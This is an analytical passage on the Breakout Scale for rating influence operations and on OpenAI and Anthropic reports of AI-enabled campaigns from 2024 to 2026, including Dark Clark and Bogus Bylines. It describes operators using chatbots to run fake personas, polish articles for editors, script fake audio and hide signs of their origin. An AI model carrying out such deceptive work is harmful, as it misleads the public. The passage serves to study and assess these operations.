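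Companies may also apply the categories differently. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic assigned Category Three to an operation in which a man in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news for livestreams. Matching videos appeared on several channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those channels' audiences. By Nimmo's definition, that could easily be a Category Two. Readers can't safely compare one company's Category Three with another's unless both explain which communities they counted.

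### Reach and effect

Even a perfectly accurate rating would describe only how far content spread, not whether it changed what anyone believed or did, which is why Nimmo chose the term "potential impact". He wrote that measuring actual impact would require later analysis of much larger data sets. He reasoned that being seen "is not enough for success", while not being seen is a sign of failure. The scale is therefore better for deflating claims than for confirming them. It would be hard to argue that an operation that stayed in Category One swung an election, but the effect of an operation remains uncertain even if it reached Category Five.

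People easily lose this distinction when they use the scale. The subtitle of the 2020 paper refers to measuring "the impact of influence operations", and OpenAI's reports give their ratings under the heading "Impact". EU DisinfoLab compared six frameworks in *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* and found that most blurred potential and actual impact. It judged that the Breakout Scale gave more weight to reach than to harm, though with some scepticism about engagement figures. It also found that only Nimmo's scale and its own index gave clear instructions for making an assessment.

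Even a Category Six rating, which refers to things that happened, requires evidence that the operation caused them. The Swiss ambassador's summons was linked fairly directly to the event that provoked it. The storming of the US Congress on 6 January 2021, which Nimmo also called a major Category Six incident, followed sustained false claims of electoral fraud. Many people, including the sitting president, had spread those claims openly, and the rating cannot separate any covert operation's contribution from theirs.

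The categories also don't depend on the size of the audience. An operation could reach about 2.8 million American adults on Instagram, as the network run from Mexico and Venezuela did, and still be a Category Two if it stayed on that platform and no journalist or celebrity picked it up. It would become a Category Five if a minister with fewer followers than that retweeted it once.

The scale also cannot measure cumulative influence, so it cannot show whether years of barely noticed posts slowly change a community's views. Indian Chronicles ran for fifteen years and repeatedly placed its articles with the Indian news agency ANI. Each placement could count as Category Four, but a hundred of them would not add up to a Category Five. Nimmo said in 2022 that he had not designed the scale to assess what influence operations as a whole do to democratic debate. When he wrote that "persistence has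 a quality of its own", he meant that investigators should keep records of persistent failures in case they later succeed, as Secondary Infektion did.

Some operators may not want to break out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, decided when each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The operator aimed for long-term engagement rather than virality, mostly in support of moderate political views, and none of the content went viral. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but that number measures the operator's effort, not how many people replied or came to trust a persona.

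*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, uses this case to argue that the Breakout Scale suits operations that seek virality and works less well where they don't need wide exposure. The proposed replacement takes account of three further things:

- individual interactions between people and AI, such as a conversation in which a chatbot tries to persuade one person
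- community integration, or how far fake personas become accepted members of a group
- information inherent to models, which would include propaganda that an AI system has absorbed and repeats in its answers

The criticism is fair, because a persona that spends a year becoming a trusted voice in a local group could matter more than a video that thousands of people scroll past, yet the Breakout Scale would put it in Category One. But the replacement gives up much of what made Nimmo's scale useful to outsiders, who can easily look up whether a newspaper embedded a tweet. Private conversations with a chatbot are visible mainly to the company that runs it, and trust within a group leaves few public traces. The paper's case studies are meant to show that the new framework measures impact accurately where the old one cannot, but checking that would require an independent measure of what people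 came to believe, which investigators lacked to begin with. Anthropic, which had itself called for new frameworks in 2025, was still using the Breakout Scale in September 2026.

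## AI-enabled campaigns in the 2024 elections and since

Before the elections of 2024, many people feared that generative AI would make influence operations far more powerful. Coverage of that fear often merges three claims:

- operators use AI
- AI helps them produce more content, or better content
- AI wins them larger audiences

In 2024 Nimmo said that influence operators were using AI and that it helped them produce content, but that he had seen no evidence that it was winning them larger audiences. An AI company can confirm from its own records that operators use its models. To show that AI helps them, the company also needs some idea of what they could have produced without it. The effect on audiences is the hardest to check, because investigators have to find the posts on other companies' platforms and work out how many real people saw them.

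### Five operations in May 2024

Nimmo had been at OpenAI for about three months when the company published *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), a report on five operations it had disrupted. Doppelganger, Spamouflage and an Iranian website operation called the International Union of Virtual Media were already well known. OpenAI named a new Russian operation on Telegram "Bad Grammar". Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, ran the fifth, using fake accounts that posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens.

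The five operations used AI for much of their routine work. Doppelganger's operators translated articles and turned them into Facebook posts, while Spamouflage's operators debugged code for a website aimed at Chinese dissidents. OpenAI found that all five had generated more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have produced without AI. But they also posted text written by people and memes copied from elsewhere, which Nimmo described in his NPR interview as "mixing the two".

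None of the five operations rated above Category Two on the Breakout Scale. Some operators used AI to write replies to their own posts, which makes a discussion look busy without adding readers. Others carelessly published the models' refusal messages.

OpenAI concluded that its services had not meaningfully increased the operations' audiences. The ratings support a slightly weaker conclusion, that AI had not helped any of the five operations break out, because an operation's views could double without moving it up a category. Spamouflage was active in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so someone could in principle compare its audience before and after it adopted the tool, but OpenAI's announcement included no such comparison.

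Nimmo did not overstate the findings. "What you have is what we've got so far," he said in Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024).

### More than 20 disruptions, four with election content

OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), published on 9 October, four weeks before the US presidential election, reported that the company had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since January. The total included a spam network that OpenAI called "Bet Bot" and hackers who wanted help with malware, so it was not a count of attempts to interfere in elections.

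OpenAI's accompanying report, *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), identified election content from only four of the networks. An Iranian operation wrote articles and comments about the American election, among other subjects. A group of accounts in Rwanda posted about the election there. Stoic briefly commented on India's election before OpenAI cut it off within 24 hours, and an operation called "A2Z" sometimes commented on European politics around the EU vote. OpenAI put all four in Category Two.

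CyberScoop named Nimmo and his colleague Michael Flossman as the report's writers. Nimmo told reporters in a briefing that operators were still experimenting and that OpenAI had no evidence of "meaningful breakthroughs in their ability to build higher audiences", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024).

The A2Z operation shows how much AI could help produce content while doing little to help it reach people. Its US-based operators ran about 150 accounts on X and Facebook and posted in at least eleven languages, often praising Azerbaijan's government. They used OpenAI's models to write biographies for the fake users, analyse other people's posts, and draft and proofread replies. OpenAI thought that an operation of this size would once have needed a large team of trolls, which would have raised its costs and the risk of leaks. Real people sometimes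 argued with the fake accounts, but typical posts with AI-generated images got between zero and five likes, shares or comments.

Relying on AI also made A2Z fragile. After OpenAI blocked the operators in early June, the accounts it had identified went silent through the European, British and French elections. Some returned in late August. A few of their new posts looked AI-generated, but the text had not come from OpenAI's models.

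### The hoax about a Russian troll

The deception in the October report with the greatest social media reach was a hoax about the use of AI. On 18 June 2024, an X account posted what looked like an error message from a Russian troll who had told ChatGPT to argue for Trump and then run out of credit. OpenAI established that its models could not have produced the message, which contained invalid code and the wrong name for the model.

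The hoaxer, probably an American, had used ChatGPT for some earlier posts, mainly to pick fights with strangers. The subjects included fantasy games, motorcycles and whether the earth is flat.

In one screenshot, the original post had five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes. Posts about it spread at least a thousand times further, reached LinkedIn and Reddit, and led journalists to contact OpenAI. The company placed the hoax at the upper end of Category Three. Of the real influence operations in the report, it rated only Stop News as high as Category Three, and judged that the hoax had spread more virally.

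This comparison is evidence against the idea that AI was the key to going viral in 2024. It is weaker evidence of what AI might do for a more skilful operator, since it rests on one joke that many people wanted to share. OpenAI took the joke's popularity as a sign that Russian operations had lost their mystique, because people enjoyed the idea of an inept troll who forgot to pay his bill. That's plausible, but the people who laughed also believed they had caught a Russian bot, and some may then have suspected more bots in ordinary arguments. Like perception hacking, the hoax relied on the expectation that Russian trolls are everywhere, though it was not perception hacking itself.

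### Dark Clark, the first Category Five

Two years later, OpenAI was still reporting operations that few people noticed, such as the data-centre posts of June 2026, for which it found no meaningful breakout. Then, on 8 October 2026, it published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about one Russian and one Iranian operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian one, "Dark Clark", Category Five, the highest rating it had given to any operation it had disrupted. News reports attributed the findings to OpenAI and did not mention Nimmo, so the judgements that follow are the company's and not necessarily his.

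The rating came from a story about schools in Peru. The operators said they had posed as the regional education authority in Lima in May 2026 and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian independence movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event had taken place. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

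The press stories confirm that an event happened and that a politician reacted. They don't prove that the operators' email caused the event, although OpenAI was confident enough to call the episode a "Russian fake". They also don't show that anyone in Poland or Peru changed their mind about Ukraine. One politician's reaction raised the rating, much as one minister's retweet had once raised Spamouflage's. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, described the ratings as measures of "severity" rather than spread.

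AI had a small part in the operation. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign material. They also ran a supposed research platform, the Social Research Center, through a fake persona called Mia Clark. The center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research by people in Latin America who did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI considered it the most complex front it had disrupted, and compared it to a fake news outlet linked to the Internet Research Agency in 2020. The phrase "AI journalists, think tanks" in Johnson's headline could suggest to readers that AI ran the center, but real researchers did most of its work.

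Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the operators did use AI to make some fakes, including supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. In one recording that OpenAI attributed to the group, released during anti-government protests in Bolivia, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare an emergency and shut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial. If ChatGPT wrote that script, AI contributed to a fake that a government felt it had to answer. But a person could easily have written it, and releasing it during the protests probably mattered more than the wording.

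Dark Clark's operators exaggerated their impact in reports to the superiors who paid them. OpenAI found that they had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, and it warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators claimed credit for an invented story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. Other investigators had already linked both to Politology, a successor to the influence business of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who was linked to the Internet Research Agency. OpenAI could not tell whether Dark Clark's operators belonged to Politology, and so may have been reporting their own group's work, or were taking credit for someone else's.

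Dark Clark's widest success depended on a deceptive email, a willing school and a politician, so it is a poor example of AI winning an audience and does not contradict what Nimmo said in 2024. It does show that operators who use AI can break out to a wider audience, and that his remarks were no guarantee that they would stay obscure.

### Bogus Bylines and the value of good English

The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", is harder to reconcile with the 2024 findings. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to write pitches to editors and polish long English articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, the earliest from July 2025. It thought the operators were probably working for hire but could not identify them. The London-based Middle East Monitor published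 at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists and has since taken down their author pages, according to NPR, which cited NBC News.

The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. The comparison is close to a natural experiment because the same people used the same tool on much the same subjects. The articles spread further because editors published them for an existing readership, as one would expect from Nimmo's 2024 point about distribution.

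But AI may have helped persuade the editors. Darren Linvill, a co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, told NPR that AI had been valuable to the Iranians "above and beyond just being a shortcut". It gave them English that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Linvill thought an Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years earlier. He was less impressed by Dark Clark's operators, whom he described as "underlings" trying to do less work, and he pointed out that using AI had helped get them caught.

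Language can expose an operation. The Russians behind the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank that OpenAI reported in August 2026, told ChatGPT to remove any sign from their comments that they were Russian. The articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models, and one called Germany's former "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. OpenAI took the phrase as evidence of machine translation from a Slavic language.

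If Linvill is right, better content and larger audiences are more closely linked than they looked in 2024, because good English can get an article past an editor and in front of an outlet's readers. This is his expert judgement, though, and testing it would require knowing how editors treated similar pitches in worse English. Some of the barriers to publication were also low. One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American progressive site, where anyone can publish without prior staff review. Indian Chronicles placed articles with a news agency for years before tools like ChatGPT existed.

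It is also unclear how many people read the stories. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk, but few of them may have seen any particular article. Johnson noted that the stories often drew few comments or reactions. AI probably helped these operators get published, but it is not known whether it helped them persuade anyone.

After exposing 30 covert influence operations, OpenAI concluded that operations placing material in real news outlets tended to reach further than those relying on fake accounts. If OpenAI judged reach by the Breakout Scale, though, the scale partly accounts for this pattern, because it rates an operation higher when mainstream media cover it.

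### What OpenAI is in a position to know

All these findings come from a company that can see only how people use its own models. Operators can use a competitor's model, or run an open-source one on their own computers, where no company monitors its use. A2Z's return in August 2024 suggests that some switch. In July 2026, researchers at INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner project found invoices showing that Politology had paid for both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, though Lautman reported that they did not establish a link to Dark Clark.

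The operations that OpenAI catches may also be the less careful ones. Outside tips reduce this problem a little, but only for operations that someone else has already noticed. OpenAI began investigating Stop News after Meta reported on it, and traced the Iranian election operation of 2024 from a list of websites that Microsoft published.

When OpenAI can see what an operator generated, it often still has to search other platforms to find out where the text went. It acknowledged in May 2024 that it did not always know how people distributed its models' output. Its evidence is therefore strongest on whether operators use AI and weakest on how many people they reach, yet its 2024 reports were most reassuring about reach.

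OpenAI also has a commercial interest in that reassurance. In the subtitle of its May 2024 announcement, it reported "no significant audience increase due to our services", a favorable finding about its own product. Meta also played down AI in a report published the day before. But Meta had found that operators' use of AI did not hinder its efforts to stop them, which does not show whether AI won them readers. The company, too, had its own platforms to defend.

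OpenAI's self-interest doesn't make its findings false. Anyone can look up the likes on a public post, and reporters checked parts of the October 2026 account. OpenAI was also willing to publish a Category Five rating. But outsiders cannot check how much the operators relied on ChatGPT, because only OpenAI has those records. Its conclusion that the two operations resembled those "of the pre-AI age", with some of the work made easier, depends heavily on them.

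The 2024 findings also cover only a limited period. OpenAI called the October report a snapshot, and the disruptions it described had taken place between June and September. It could not cover the last weeks before the American vote on 5 November, and OpenAI's statement that "we have not seen evidence" did not predict what would happen later. Investigators can be slow to find an operation even when it publishes openly. The first Bogus Bylines article that OpenAI identified had appeared about fifteen months before the company told the public about the operation.
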